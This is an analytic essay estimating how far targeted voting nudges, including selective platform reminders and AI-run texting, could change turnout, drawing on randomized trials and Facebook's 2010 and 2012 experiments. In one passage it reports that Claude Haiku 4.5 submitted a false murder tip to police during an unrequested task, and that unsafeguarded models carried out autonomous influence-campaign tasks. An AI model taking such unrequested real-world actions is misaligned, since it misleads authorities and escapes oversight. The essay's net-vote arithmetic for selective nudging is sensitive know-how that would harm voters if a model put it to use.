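# How much could AI-targeted nudges shift who turns out to vote?

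## What would have to be true for a nudge to change an election

An election's result depends on what people think of the candidates and on which people vote. Turnout is the share of eligible or registered people who cast a ballot, and the figure differs depending on which of the two groups a study uses. A nudge here is a message, a reminder or a change in what a person sees that alters behaviour without force or payment. Nudges can mobilize people who would otherwise have stayed home, or demobilize likely voters by discouraging, deceiving or distracting them. If either effect is stronger among one side's supporters, the margin changes even if nobody changes their mind, which is called differential turnout. AI software can now choose whom to contact, what to send and when to send it, separately for each of millions of people.

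In *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain (2014) described a hypothetical close race in which Mark Zuckerberg privately prefers one candidate. Zuckerberg has Facebook put a prompt to vote in the feeds of tens of millions of users, much as the company did in a 2010 experiment that raised turnout. The experiment chose at random who wouldn't see the prompt, but Zuckerberg uses people's "likes" to predict their party and leaves out those who would probably vote for the other candidate, which changes the election result. Zittrain called this "digital gerrymandering".

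The nudging in the story might never come out, partly because every prompt is true and the people with most cause to complain see nothing unusual. Anyone can see a doctored home page, but a personalized feed has no standard version to compare it with, and the terms of service already let the company arrange the feed as it likes. Even so, Zittrain, writing in The New Republic, opposed a law against the practice because he held that American companies have a First Amendment right to present content as they see fit. He wanted firms to volunteer as "information fiduciaries", with duties modelled on those of doctors and lawyers. They would give up personalizing feeds for their own ideological ends, and they might keep audit trails of how they use personal data and let users view an unpersonalized feed.

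For a nudge to change an election, the sender must reach a lot of people, the nudge must change whether some of them vote, and those people must lean heavily toward one side. The votes gained must exceed the margin, and nobody must discover the nudge early enough to respond. Zittrain took most of these conditions as given, which is fair enough in a magazine article, but an analyst has to put a number on each.

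### Who could try it

Of everything potential voters see, a campaign controls only what it sends to the names on its list. Reminding only one's own supporters is ordinary campaigning, so Zittrain's scenario is alarming mostly because of who does it, at what scale and how quietly. In 2026, the new element is that a bot can answer voters' texts. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes firms whose software holds text conversations with voters, usually after a human has written the opening line. One of them, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts that year, which led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. According to *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026), a West Virginia Democrat who described himself as "personally pretty against AI" was among the users by late October.

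A platform controls what appears in its feed. In its plans for the midterms, Meta (2026) described voting notifications at the top of Facebook and Instagram feeds and said that state and local officials had sent more than a billion Voting Alerts through Facebook. The tool in Zittrain's story therefore already exists and is used every cycle, though no one has shown that it treats users differently. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of California Rep. Kevin Mullin (2026) raised the concern that an automated AI system could approve changes to Meta's algorithms that human privacy and safety teams used to review. If so, reminders could reach one side's voters more than the other's without anyone having decided that they should.

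An AI company controls what its assistant answers and what it volunteers. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a feature that brings registration deadlines and polling places into ChatGPT. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner in its assistant, Claude, that sends American users with such questions to a nonpartisan voter guide. Neither company describes varying these features by the user's politics, but either would be well placed to do so, since users may have told the assistant their politics.

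A foreign government has its own fake accounts and fabricated material but must deliver them through someone else's channel. *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (Bond, 2026) reported that Kremlin-backed groups were renewing tactics from earlier elections. *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (Meduza, 2026) covered one campaign that US intelligence attributes to Russia, in which fake celebrity videos urged Americans not to vote for Democrats. That campaign was more about persuasion than turnout. Targeting is the part that would matter for turnout, and *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) quoted Senator Mark Warner saying that AI tools can help foreign actors "identify audiences to target". The article also said it was unclear whether anyone was yet using such tactics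 against the midterms.

Last, a model might act on its own, using whatever accounts and tools people have given it. Anthropic tested whether its models could plan and run an entire influence campaign without human prompting. The latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place. Without safeguards, two of them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. These results date from April 2026 and are best treated as a lower bound on what models can do.

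Models sometimes take real actions that nobody specifically asked for. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, set to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, the Associated Press reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). Police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). A single false tip is far from a turnout campaign, but if a model did interfere with turnout, a similar delay could mean that the company reported it only after the election.

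### What the records contain

Most of the evidence on turnout comes from the United States, because states there keep public lists of registered voters that record which elections each person voted in. These lists, called voter files, never record whom someone voted for, as Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the files explains. Commercial vendors combine the state lists, add consumer data, and model two scores for each person. The turnout score estimates how likely the person is to vote, and the support score estimates which side they favour.

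These scores are useful but rather rough. In *Commercial Voter Files and the Study of U.S. Politics* (2018), Igielnik, Keeter and colleagues matched about 4,000 survey panelists to five commercial files. The modelled party agreed with panelists' self-reported party 67% of the time on average, ranging from 59% to 76% across the files. Turnout scores predicted habitual voters well and everyone else less well. In one file, the quarter of panelists with the lowest scores had an average predicted turnout of 27%, but 68% of them voted. People who join survey panels are unusually engaged, which may account for some of the gap. The data cover the 2016 election, and vendors have had ten years to improve.

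### Measuring an effect

Comparing turnout among people whom campaigns contacted with turnout among people they didn't overstates the effect of contact, because campaigns go after people who tend to vote anyway. Gerber and Green (2014) call this selection bias in *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization*. They add that people who wrongly remember a campaign contacting them also tend to wrongly remember voting. Both problems are good reasons not to believe an influential body of survey work that put the effect of contact at about ten percentage points (a rise from 50% to 51% is one point).

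A randomized experiment avoids this problem. Researchers randomly choose some voters from a list to get a message, send the rest nothing, and check the voter file after the election to see who voted. With enough people, the two groups differ only in the message and by chance. When researchers can't assign people at random, they look for a natural experiment, in which something such as the date of a football match sorts people as if at random. That assumption is the method's weak point, and researchers have to justify it in each case.

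Gregg Murray and Richard Matland ran a randomized experiment in Brownsville, Texas, that shows how one study can yield two quite different estimates. Gerber and Green report that 7,580 people were assigned to door-to-door canvassing and 3,844 to a control group. Turnout was 34.9% in the canvassing group and 33.3% in the control group. The 1.6-point difference is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect on everyone on the canvassers' list, including those who never came to the door. But canvassers spoke to only 22% of the list. If the visits did nothing for the other 78%, that 22% must account for the whole difference, and the effect on those reached is 1.6 ÷ 0.22, or about 7.3 points.

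Both figures are correct, but applying the 7.3 to a whole list would in this case overstate the votes gained by a factor of four and a half. It is also risky to apply an effect measured in a low-salience election, one that already gets little attention, to a high-salience one. Gerber and Green, for instance, could not distinguish the effect of canvassing from zero in high-turnout elections.

### From an effect to net votes

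Net votes are the votes that the favoured side gains minus those that the other side gains. The rule for estimating them is short:

net votes = people targeted × turnout effect × (2q − 1)

Here q is the share of the people moved who favour the intended side. The first two terms give the number of people whose behaviour changes. A share q of them helps the intended side and a share 1 − q hurts it, so the net gain per person moved is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1.

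If a nudge raises turnout among one million people by 0.25 percentage points, it produces 2,500 extra voters. With q = 0.9, 2,250 of them favour the intended side and 250 the other, for a net gain of 2,000 votes. A gain of that size usually won't change the result, but it can in a very close race. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

The turnout effect in the rule is the intention-to-treat effect. Anyone starting from an effect on those reached has to multiply by the share reached as well:

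net votes = people targeted × share reached × effect on those reached × (2q − 1)

The same rule covers demobilization. If a nudge lowers turnout by 0.25 points among a million people, 2,500 people stay home. If only 10% of them favour the intended side, both the effect and the bracket are negative, and the intended side again gains a net 2,000 votes. Each person whose turnout changes shifts the margin by one vote, whereas converting an opponent who was going to vote anyway shifts it by two, which is an advantage of persuasion where it works.

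The net gain depends heavily on q. At 0.67, the average accuracy that Igielnik and colleagues found for party, the same 2,500 extra voters yield only 850 net votes. At 0.5 they yield none, however many people the nudge moves. A sender can raise q by contacting only people whose support scores leave little doubt, but this shortens the list. However, q applies only to the people the nudge moves, and their preferences may be harder to predict than those of the list as a whole. Among the Pew panelists who said they had voted in 2016, 51% appeared in all five files, against 15% of those who said they had not. The files therefore give the poorest coverage of occasional voters, the people a reminder might bring out.

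The rule leaves out spillover, the effect on people nobody contacted. David Nickerson found spillover in Denver and Minneapolis among the housemates of people whom canvassers had urged to vote. Where there is good evidence of spillover, an analyst should add it as a separate term with its own q, since housemates and friends don't always agree about politics.

### How small an effect a study can find

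Turnout effects of a quarter of a point are small enough to vanish in the noise of most studies. The smallest detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find. For two equal groups it is roughly:

smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

with n people in each group and turnout p written as a proportion. This is a special case of the general formula in J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research network that runs randomized trials. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the gap that luck alone would open between the two groups. The 2.8, a rounding that Jakiela, in *Power Calculations*, also uses, is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A result has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant at the usual 5% level, and the true effect has to sit another 0.84 beyond that for the study to clear the bar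 four times out of five.

At 50% turnout the rule gives these values:

| People in each group | Smallest detectable effect |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 2.0 points |
| 100,000 | 0.6 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 points |

Detecting the 0.25-point effect in the example above would take about 627,000 people in each group, and detecting an effect half that size would take four times as many. A smaller study that reports "no significant effect" has not shown that there was no effect. In the Brownsville trial, for example, the smallest detectable effect was about 2.6 points under the rule, adjusted for the trial's unequal groups. The trial measured an effect of 1.6 points, so it cannot settle on its own whether canvassing worked there. Gerber and Green sensibly pool many such trials.

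Low contact rates make an effect even harder to detect. J-PAL's guide notes that if only half of the treatment group gets the treatment, a study needs four times the sample to find the same effect on those reached. At Brownsville's 22% contact rate, it would need about 21 times the sample. All of this also assumes that the analyst knows who was in which group, which the sender of a nudge does but a regulator usually doesn't.

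### Five kinds of conduct

"Suppressing turnout" can refer to very different acts. An effect size measured on one of them tells an analyst little about the others, and the law does not treat them alike, so the first job in any real case is to decide which of these happened:

- Selective truthful reminders: accurate prompts or voting information that go only to people likely to back one side. This is Zittrain's case. Any wrong lies in who was left out.
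- Discouraging opinion: material that makes voting seem pointless, or makes a side's own candidate seem not worth the trouble. It may be unfair or cynical, but no official record can prove it false.
- False information about how to vote: wrong facts about the date, the place, the method or who is eligible. Anyone can check these against what election officials publish.
- Threats: messages that lead people to expect some harm if they vote.
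- Pure distraction: something with no political content at all that takes up a person's time or attention when they would otherwise have voted. It contains nothing false, and need not mention the election.

Company rules cover the items on this list unevenly. Meta's published list for 2026 includes voter interference, electoral violence and inaccurate information about when, where and how to vote. It does not include a true reminder shown to only half the electorate, or an unusually absorbing feed on election day. OpenAI's outright ban on demobilization is broader, but it applies to the people who use its products. OpenAI says it designs ChatGPT itself not to conceal relevant facts in order to nudge a user in a particular direction, which is closer to what worried Zittrain.

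## Estimating the effect of a direct message to vote

The truthful reminder is by far the easiest of the five kinds of conduct to quantify. American researchers have run randomized trials of letters, calls and visits since the late 1990s, and later of texts. Most of these trials were open attempts to raise turnout, but their results apply fairly well to Zittrain's case, because leaving out one side's supporters changes q, the partisan share of the people moved, but probably changes little about how the message affects those who still get it.

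### Texts

The best starting point for estimating the effect of a text message is an experiment published in 2026, which researchers ran during the 2018 midterms with Vote.org, a nonprofit that registers and mobilizes voters. Northeastern Global News describes it in *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. The researchers randomly assigned about 7.1 million people in more than two dozen states to get texts or not. Turnout was 0.25 percentage points higher among people assigned to get texts, or 2.5 extra voters per thousand. Katherine Haenschen, one of the researchers, said the experiment had more participants than all other published text experiments combined.

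*We sent 25 million "cold" text messages and ran 16 different RCTs*, by Mann and Haenschen, summarizes a set of memos with more detail on the same programme. ("Cold" means that the recipients had no earlier dealings with the sender.) The estimated average effect on in-person voting in the memos, which cover a slightly different set of people, was 0.26 points. The programme targeted people of colour and unmarried women, so the estimate strictly applies only to them. Some texts probably went to the wrong phone. When the evaluators excluded doubtful phone-number matches and texts that urged only early voting, the average rose to 0.42 points.

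A text can only reach people whose numbers the sender has. In two American experiments from 2009 and 2010, researchers had valid mobile numbers for 5% and 10% of registered voters. Vendors have far more numbers now, but an analyst should still apply the 0.25 estimate only to the people a sender can text, not to everyone on the voter file.

The programme tested several messages against a standard one, which gave the election date and the recipient's polling place. In one test, a text reminding people that whether they vote is public record raised turnout by 0.50 points. A text saying their vote could influence the election raised it by 0.26 points, and the standard text raised it by 0.11. In another test, asking people to get friends and family to vote raised turnout by 0.22 points, compared with 0.10 for the standard text, while a prompt to set a calendar reminder had no significant effect.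 Naming the candidates for governor or offering a digital "I Voted" sticker did no better than the standard text.

The average is a safer central estimate than 0.50, which is better treated as a high case. The standard text raised turnout by 0.10, 0.11, 0.24 and 0.50 points in four different tests, so much of the variation comes from chance and from who was in each test. The public-record message also came first in a test on people who had requested mail ballots, at 0.28 points, but it did no better than the standard text in a Mississippi run-off that November.

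In 13 states where many people vote early in person, the researchers also randomized which kind of voting the texts encouraged. Texts about Election Day raised turnout by 0.28 points. Texts about both early voting and Election Day raised it by 0.32, which was not significantly more. Texts that urged only early voting did not significantly raise turnout. According to Haenschen, they "just prompted the same number of voters to vote earlier". Early-vote counts could have made these texts look very effective, because analysts need the complete voter file to tell whether an early vote is an additional vote or one that would otherwise have been cast later.

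Texting is cheap per person, but each extra vote costs far more. The in-person programme cost about 22 cents for each person on the list, so with a turnout effect of 0.26 points, each extra voter cost about $86. The memos call each extra voter a "net vote" whichever side they favour, but a partisan sender with q = 0.9 would pay about $107 for each vote added to the margin.

Costs were much lower in Georgia's run-off that December, when one text added 0.39 points at $23 per extra voter and two texts added 0.57 points at $30. The second text cost about $47 for each voter it added, roughly twice as much as the first. Multiplying the effect of one message by the number of messages sent can therefore overstate their total effect.

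European trials have mostly found larger effects. Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues ran four text experiments with more than 300,000 voters around two elections in Denmark. The effects ranged from 0.33 to 1.82 points, with a pooled average of 0.74. In one experiment, texts that arrived before Election Day had a larger effect than texts that arrived on the day. This doesn't conflict with the Vote.org result, because that trial varied which day the text asked people to vote on, rather than when it arrived. Unlike the Georgia trial, the Danish one found no additional effect from sending more than one message, and wording generally made no significant difference.

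*When is a Reminder Enough?* estimates that a direct message raised turnout in Norwegian municipal elections by 0.96 percentage points among native voters over 30 and 4.58 points among young natives. The larger estimate describes one responsive group in a local election, so it is a poor default for other voters.

A much larger Swedish trial suggests that the typical European figure is too high. Before the 2019 European Parliament election, researchers texted 250,000 people randomly chosen from about 3.2 million and used national registers to see who voted. Turnout rose by 0.3 points, with a confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.13 to 0.48. Earlier text experiments had averaged about 0.8 points. The researchers had expected a lower figure, partly because most earlier trials were much smaller and many were not preregistered, meaning that no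 analysis plan was published before the results were seen. Small trials tend to be published when they happen to find a large effect. The two very large trials, in different countries and different kinds of election, found increases of 0.25 and 0.3 points, and that agreement is the best reason to start with an estimate in that range.

The Swedish registers also show who lives and works with whom, so the researchers could look for spillover:

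- Each texted person in a household raised the turnout of the others by an estimated 0.15 points, about half the direct effect. The interval ran from −0.03 to 0.34, so the true figure could be zero.
- Having a texted colleague made no difference, and the researchers could rule out a workplace effect as small as 0.1 points.
- Among household members who were unlikely to vote, turnout fell by 0.45 points for each other member who got a text. It fell by 0.9 points when the text arrived at lunchtime.

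The last result was unexpected. The researchers' best guess, which they call speculative, is that a midday text leads someone who would have voted with their family on Election Day to vote early and alone instead. They had no data on who voted early. For a forecast, it seems best to assume a text has no spillover within the household, and to try 0.15 points per housemate as an alternative.

### Letters

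Researchers have run enough trials of letters, calls and visits to average the results. Mann and Haenschen's *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, republished by the turnout organization VoteAmerica, re-analysed 240 American experiments. It classed even-year general elections, when voters choose the US House of Representatives, as high-salience. It classed all other elections as low-salience, including primaries, run-offs and local elections held on their own date.

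In the re-analysis, an ordinary letter raised turnout only slightly, by 0.46 percentage points in low-salience elections and 0.28 in high-salience ones. Letters from a party or candidate may do even less. *Getting the Message Out*, by Fortier-Chouinard, Bodet and colleagues, cites an earlier pooled estimate of 0.5 points for nonpartisan mail without social pressure and 0.01 points for partisan mail, with an interval of −0.1 to 0.1. A campaign that sends its own supporters an ordinary advocacy letter might therefore barely raise their turnout.

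Social pressure works much better. It means telling people that others can find out whether they voted, which is true in the United States because voter files are open. Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, tested it before Michigan's primary in August 2006. They randomly divided about 180,000 households into a control group of roughly 100,000, which got nothing, and four groups of about 20,000, each of which got one letter. All four letters urged people to do their civic duty, and three of them added some pressure:

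| Letter | Turnout | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (control group) | 29.7% | – |
| Civic duty only | 31.5% | +1.8 points |
| Adds that researchers will check public records to see who votes | 32.2% | +2.5 points |
| Adds the household's own voting record | 34.5% | +4.8 points |
| Adds the neighbours' voting records and promises an updated list after the election | 37.8% | +8.1 points |

An effect of 8.1 points is the high end for any single letter and a poor default estimate. The contest was a summer primary in which fewer than a third of the control group voted, so there were many occasional voters to bring out. J-PAL notes that the effect faded over time. It also notes that many households who received their neighbours' records phoned to get off the mailing list, so the method would be a very poor choice for a sender who wanted to stay unnoticed.

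Later trials mostly used gentler letters and found smaller effects. Mann and Haenschen estimate that social-pressure mail raised turnout by an average of 2.45 points across 15 experiments in low-salience elections. Their average for high-salience elections was 1.38 points, based on only five experiments with results between 0.2 and 3.4.

The social-pressure label also covers some very mild messages. The Movement Cooperative's *Optimizing Two Waves of People Powered Postcards* (2023) reports a campaign-side test from the 2022 midterms in which postcards raised turnout by 0.23 points on average. The best single message was the social-pressure version, at 0.26 points, less than a fifth of the pooled estimate of 1.38 for social-pressure mail in big elections. Before using 1.38, an analyst should read the letter to check whether it shows people their own voting record or only mentions that records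 exist.

### Calls and visits

Among people who open the door, canvassing may well be the most effective way to increase turnout. Mann and Haenschen estimate that a visit raises turnout by 4.58 percentage points in low-salience elections and 3.05 in high-salience ones. A call from a volunteer raises it by 3.62 and 2.28 points, and a call from a paid caller by 1.66 and 0.74. These are all effects on the people reached, whereas the figures for letters and texts are intention-to-treat effects. Comparing the two without converting them is probably the most common cause of badly wrong turnout forecasts.

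The conversion depends on the share reached. Canvassers typically reach 25% to 30% of a list, and volunteer phone banks about 10% to 12%. Professional phone surveys reached 36% of the people they tried in 1997 and only 6% in 2018. For a list of one million people in a high-salience election, the forecasts change like this:

| Channel | Share reached | Extra voters, misreading the effect | Extra voters, converted |
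| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canvassing | 25% | 30,500 | 7,625 |
| Volunteer calls | 10% | 22,800 | 2,280 |
| Paid calls | 6% | 7,400 | 444 |
| Cold texts | already included | 2,200 | 2,200 |

The misreading inflates the canvassing forecast by a factor of four and the paid-call forecast by a factor of almost 17. It also makes paid calls seem to produce more than three times as many voters as texts, when texts actually produce about five times as many as paid calls. The mistake is easy to make because the published re-analysis at one point describes the conversion as dividing by the contact rate, although the calculations in Mann and Haenschen's *Supplemental Materials for A Meta-Analysis of Voter Mobilization Tactics by Electoral Salience* correctly multiply by it.

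Dividing by the contact rate is correct when converting the effect on people assigned a visit into the effect on those reached, as in the Brownsville trial, but it magnifies noise. Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues (2016), in *Is Door-to-Door Canvassing Effective in Europe?*, report a small Danish trial in which turnout was 3.8 points lower among people assigned to a visit. Canvassers reached only 24% of households, so the estimated effect on those reached was −15.4 points, with a standard error of 13.9. That estimate is too imprecise to show that the visits reduced turnout.

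Bhatti and colleagues pooled the European canvassing trials and found an effect of 0.78 percentage points on those reached, with an interval of −0.16 to 1.71, compared with 2.50 points for American trials. The European evidence is thin, but it is a good reason not to apply American canvassing figures outside the United States. At a 30% contact rate, 0.78 points is an intention-to-treat effect of about 0.23 points, roughly the same as that of a text message.

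### Why the biggest elections are the hardest to move

In every comparison that Mann and Haenschen report, the effect is smaller in high-salience elections, by 33% to 76%. One reason is that a presidential race gets most people with any interest in politics to vote without prompting, and the rest tend to care less about politics, know less about it and feel less duty to vote.

The other reason is competition from other messages. A trial measures what a message adds to whatever the control group already hears. In a quiet local election, that may be nothing. In a presidential year, several campaigns are already contacting the same voters, so the trial measures what one more contact adds to a dozen others.

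The upper end of the 33% to 76% range is weakly supported. It appears to come from texts to people who had signed up to hear from the sender, where the effect fell from 2.90 points to 0.68. The 2.90 comes from a single experiment with an interval of −10 to +16 points, too wide to show whether the texts raised or lowered turnout. Without that comparison, the discounts run from 33% for canvassing to 62% for cold texts, so a discount of a third to three-fifths is easier to defend.

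Even that may not apply to every small election. Fortier-Chouinard and colleagues analysed 125 mail experiments from several countries and found larger effects in primaries, but no clear difference by overall turnout, margin of victory or whether the election was local. Bhatti and colleagues likewise found no strong link between turnout and the effect of canvassing. Researchers can't randomly assign how important an election is, so trials in primaries may differ from trials in general elections in other ways, such as whom they targeted. The discount is best treated as a reasonable adjustment when applying a primary result to a general election, and a weaker guide elsewhere.

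Presidential elections, where a hidden nudge would matter most, have the least evidence. Only 40 of the 240 experiments took place in presidential years. In 16 of those, ordinary mail raised turnout by an average of 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.43 in midterms. The 0.22-point estimate for cold texts in high-salience elections comes from four trials, all from 2016, and one seven-state trial has two-thirds of the weight. *2016 "cold" SMS GOTV test results*, by Gold, Rosmarin and colleagues, found that texts with polling locations raised turnout by 0.2 points at $128 per extra voter. The Vote.org experiment supplied the missing midterm estimate and found a similar effect of 0.25 points.

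Researchers struggle to publish trials that find no effect, while campaigns may keep their successes secret, so nobody knows whether the published average is too high or too low. The 240 experiments come from the 2019 edition of Green and Gerber's *Get Out the Vote*, and many of the calls and visits in it date from the early 2000s, when people were more likely to answer the phone.

For a general election, 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points is a sound estimate of how much a text or an ordinary nonpartisan letter raises turnout. An estimate above one point needs a specific justification, such as a letter that shows people their own voting record. The estimates below are all intention-to-treat effects, calculated with the contact rates given above. They are averages over whole lists, and some groups of voters respond more than others. Costs are in the dollars of the year given, and the canvassing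 figure, from The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cost of Door-to-Door Canvassing is $19 Per Vote, Research Finds* (2004), is too old to use in a budget.

| Channel | Low-salience effect (points) | High-salience effect (points) | Cost per extra vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cold text | 0.58 | 0.22 (2016), 0.25 (2018) | $23–30 (2018 run-off), $86 (2018 midterm), $128 (2016 presidential) |
| Ordinary mail | 0.46 | 0.28 | Not known |
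| Social-pressure mail | 2.45 | 1.38 | Not known |
| Canvassing, 25% reached | 1.15 | 0.76 | $19 (2004) |
| Volunteer calls, 10% reached | 0.36 | 0.23 | Not known |
| Paid calls, 6% reached | 0.10 | 0.04 | Not known |
| Recorded calls | 0.58 (five trials) | 0.00 (two trials) | Not known |

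## Estimating the effect of what a social platform shows

A campaign needs a phone number or an address for everyone it contacts, and it pays for every message. A social platform can show most of its users a reminder at once for almost no money, so even a very small effect could add up to many votes. The best evidence on such reminders comes from Facebook, which let researchers randomize its Election Day message in 2010 and 2012. Three experiments from 2020 instead measured the effects of political adverts on Facebook and Instagram and of leaving the platforms.

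### The 2010 reminder

Zittrain based his story on the 2010 experiment, which covered every American adult who opened Facebook on 2 November, the day of the midterm elections. Bond, Fariss and colleagues, in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, describe three groups:

| Group | Users | Shown at the top of the feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social message | 60,055,176 | Encouragement to vote, a polling-place link, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had clicked it, and photos of up to six friends who had |
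| Information only | 611,044 | The same, without the friends' photos |
| Control | 613,096 | Nothing |

The split is so lopsided because Facebook wanted as many people as possible to vote, according to National Geographic's *A 61 million person experiment on Facebook*.

To find out who voted, the researchers obtained voter files from 13 states that list full names and birth dates. Facebook didn't want anyone to link a named user to a voting record, so the researchers devised a workaround, which *Yahtzee* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2013) describes. They turned each registered person's name and birth date into a code, used the codes to sort people into random groups, and gave Facebook only the number in each group who had voted. Facebook sorted its users in the same way. One round reveals almost nothing about any user. But over many rounds with new groups, the counts average slightly high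 for people who voted and slightly low for registered people who didn't. With enough rounds, the researchers can classify each user with an error rate of about 5%. Names had to match exactly, so someone listed as Robert on the voter file and Bob on Facebook was excluded. That left 6.3 million matched users.

Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher in the social-message group than in the control group, with a standard error of 0.17 and an interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.72. The information-only message had an estimated effect of 0.00 points, and Bond and colleagues conclude that the friends' faces made the difference. The faces probably did help, since turnout was also 0.39 points higher with the social message than with the information-only message. But the interval for the information-only message runs from about −0.55 to +0.55, so it may have worked as well as a typical text message.

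Clicks were a poor guide to turnout. Of the people who saw the information-only message, 18% clicked "I Voted", compared with 20% of those who also saw friends' faces. A platform judging the messages by engagement would therefore have rated them nearly equal, although only the one with faces had a detectable effect on turnout.

Although the study included 61 million users, only 1% of them were in the control group and only about a tenth matched a voting record, which left roughly 63,000 control users for the comparison. The smallest detectable effect, at 2.8 standard errors, was about 0.48 points, which is larger than the estimated effect of 0.39 points. A study in that position needs some luck to get a significant result, so the true effect is more likely to be below 0.39 points than above it.

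### How 0.39 points became 60,000 votes

Bond and colleagues estimate that the social message added about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends. The direct estimate looks like a mistake, because a 0.39% increase among 60 million users would be about 234,000 votes.

The explanation is in Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, who report the 2012 repeat and say that they scaled up its results in the same way as in 2010. They multiply the effect by the number of users who got the message and matched a voting record, then divide by 0.40, because the 13 states have about 40% of the country's registered voters. For 2010, the steps are:

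- 98% of 6.3 million matched users got the social message, or about 6.2 million people.
- Dividing by 0.40 gives about 15.4 million such people nationally.
- An effect of 0.39 points on 15.4 million people is about 60,000 votes.

The estimate of 60,000 votes assumes that the message had no effect on the 45 million or so people who saw it but weren't matched to voting records. Many of them were probably not registered, and in most states they couldn't have voted that day regardless of the message. Others were registered under a slightly different name and may have responded as the matched users did. So 60,000 is a cautious figure, but applying the 0.39-point effect to everyone who saw the message gives 234,000, which is too high. Sampling error matters just as much, since the interval around 0.39 points corresponds to a range of about 9,000 to 111,000 votes.

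An analyst should multiply an effect by the number of registered voters a platform reaches rather than by its user count, which can exceed the number of people old enough to vote. In 2012, 254 million Facebook accounts were eligible for the experiment, but the United States had 236 million people of voting age in 2010.

### Votes through friends

The estimate of 280,000 indirect votes depends on how the researchers defined a close friend. They ranked each user's friendships by how much the two people interacted on the site and counted the top fifth as close friends, about ten per user. For each close friend who got the social message, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Messages to other Facebook friends made no detectable difference. The effect added up to about 1.8 percentage points across all of a user's close friends, or about 280,000 votes among the same 15.4 million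 people.

To check whether this was chance, the researchers kept the friendship network as it was and repeatedly shuffled who was labeled as having received the message. In 95% of the shuffles, the per-friend effect fell between −0.181 and 0.174 points. The real figure is outside that range, but not by much. James Fowler, one of the researchers, told UC San Diego that "the main driver of behavior change is not the message" but the network.

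That may be right, but it's a large claim to base on one experiment. It implies that a message to one close friend raised a person's turnout by more than half as much as a message to the person themselves, and that this effect was repeated about ten times. The Swedish text trial found only weak evidence of spillover at home and none at work. A forecast should start with the direct effect and include the effect through friends as an alternative case.

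UC San Diego also reported no evidence that the effect differed between liberals and conservatives. A reminder shown to everyone should therefore add votes on both sides and barely change the margin, unless the platform's users lean one way. In Zittrain's scenario, Facebook hides the reminder from one side, but someone who never sees it may still vote because a close friend did. Indirect votes would then split more evenly between the parties than direct ones, so an analyst who includes them should give them a lower q.

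### The 2012 repeat

On the day of the 2012 presidential election, Jones and colleagues separately varied the banner at the top of the feed, which showed friends who had voted, and the posts further down that reported a friend's vote. Users in 2010 had seen the two together. This time, 96% of users were assigned to both, 1% to neither, and the rest to just one.

Among 15.1 million matched users, turnout was 74.08% with both the banner and the posts and 73.91% with neither. The 0.17-point difference could easily be chance. Adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010, which removes some of the noise, raised the estimate to 0.24 points, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.44. This kind of adjustment is routine and sensible, but a result that is significant only after adjustment is a little less convincing. The separate estimates were 0.12 points for the banner and 0.10 for the posts, and neither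 was significant, so the experiment couldn't show which of the two was responsible for the effect.

The fall from 0.39 to 0.24 overstates the difference between the two results, because the 2010 figure covers only people who opened Facebook on Election Day, while the 2012 figure includes everyone matched, a third of whom never logged in. The researchers had to include them because Facebook also sent phone notifications to the banner group. These brought some people to the site, so those who logged in were no longer comparable across groups. Dividing 0.24 by the share who logged in gives about 0.35 points, close to the 2010 result.

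The same scaling gives about 90,000 direct votes, more than in 2010 because Facebook had grown. Each close friend assigned to the banner raised a person's chance of voting by 0.10 percentage points, while friends' exposure to the posts had no detectable effect. This time the researchers counted only the top tenth of friendships as close, about five per user, and estimated 180,000 indirect votes.

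A reasonable central estimate is that a platform's own reminder in a presidential election raises turnout by 0.24 percentage points among all registered users, and by 0.35 points among those who log in on election day. The lower figure is almost the same as the effect of a cold text, so the platform's advantage is that it reaches more people.

### Adverts bought on the platform

Campaigns can't buy Facebook's banner, but they can buy adverts, and the largest test of these found a much smaller effect. In the eight months before the 2020 election, Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million on social media adverts against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. It randomly excluded some voters from the programme. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues compared the turnout of 1.71 million targeted voters with that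 of 288,000 similar excluded voters. All had middling support and turnout scores and, according to Acronym's models, paid little attention to politics or had no degree.

The average targeted voter was shown adverts 754 times, so this trial avoids a common criticism of earlier ones, that they showed people too few adverts to have any effect. Even so, there was no clear effect on average turnout. The estimate was −0.06 percentage points, with an interval of −0.30 to 0.17.

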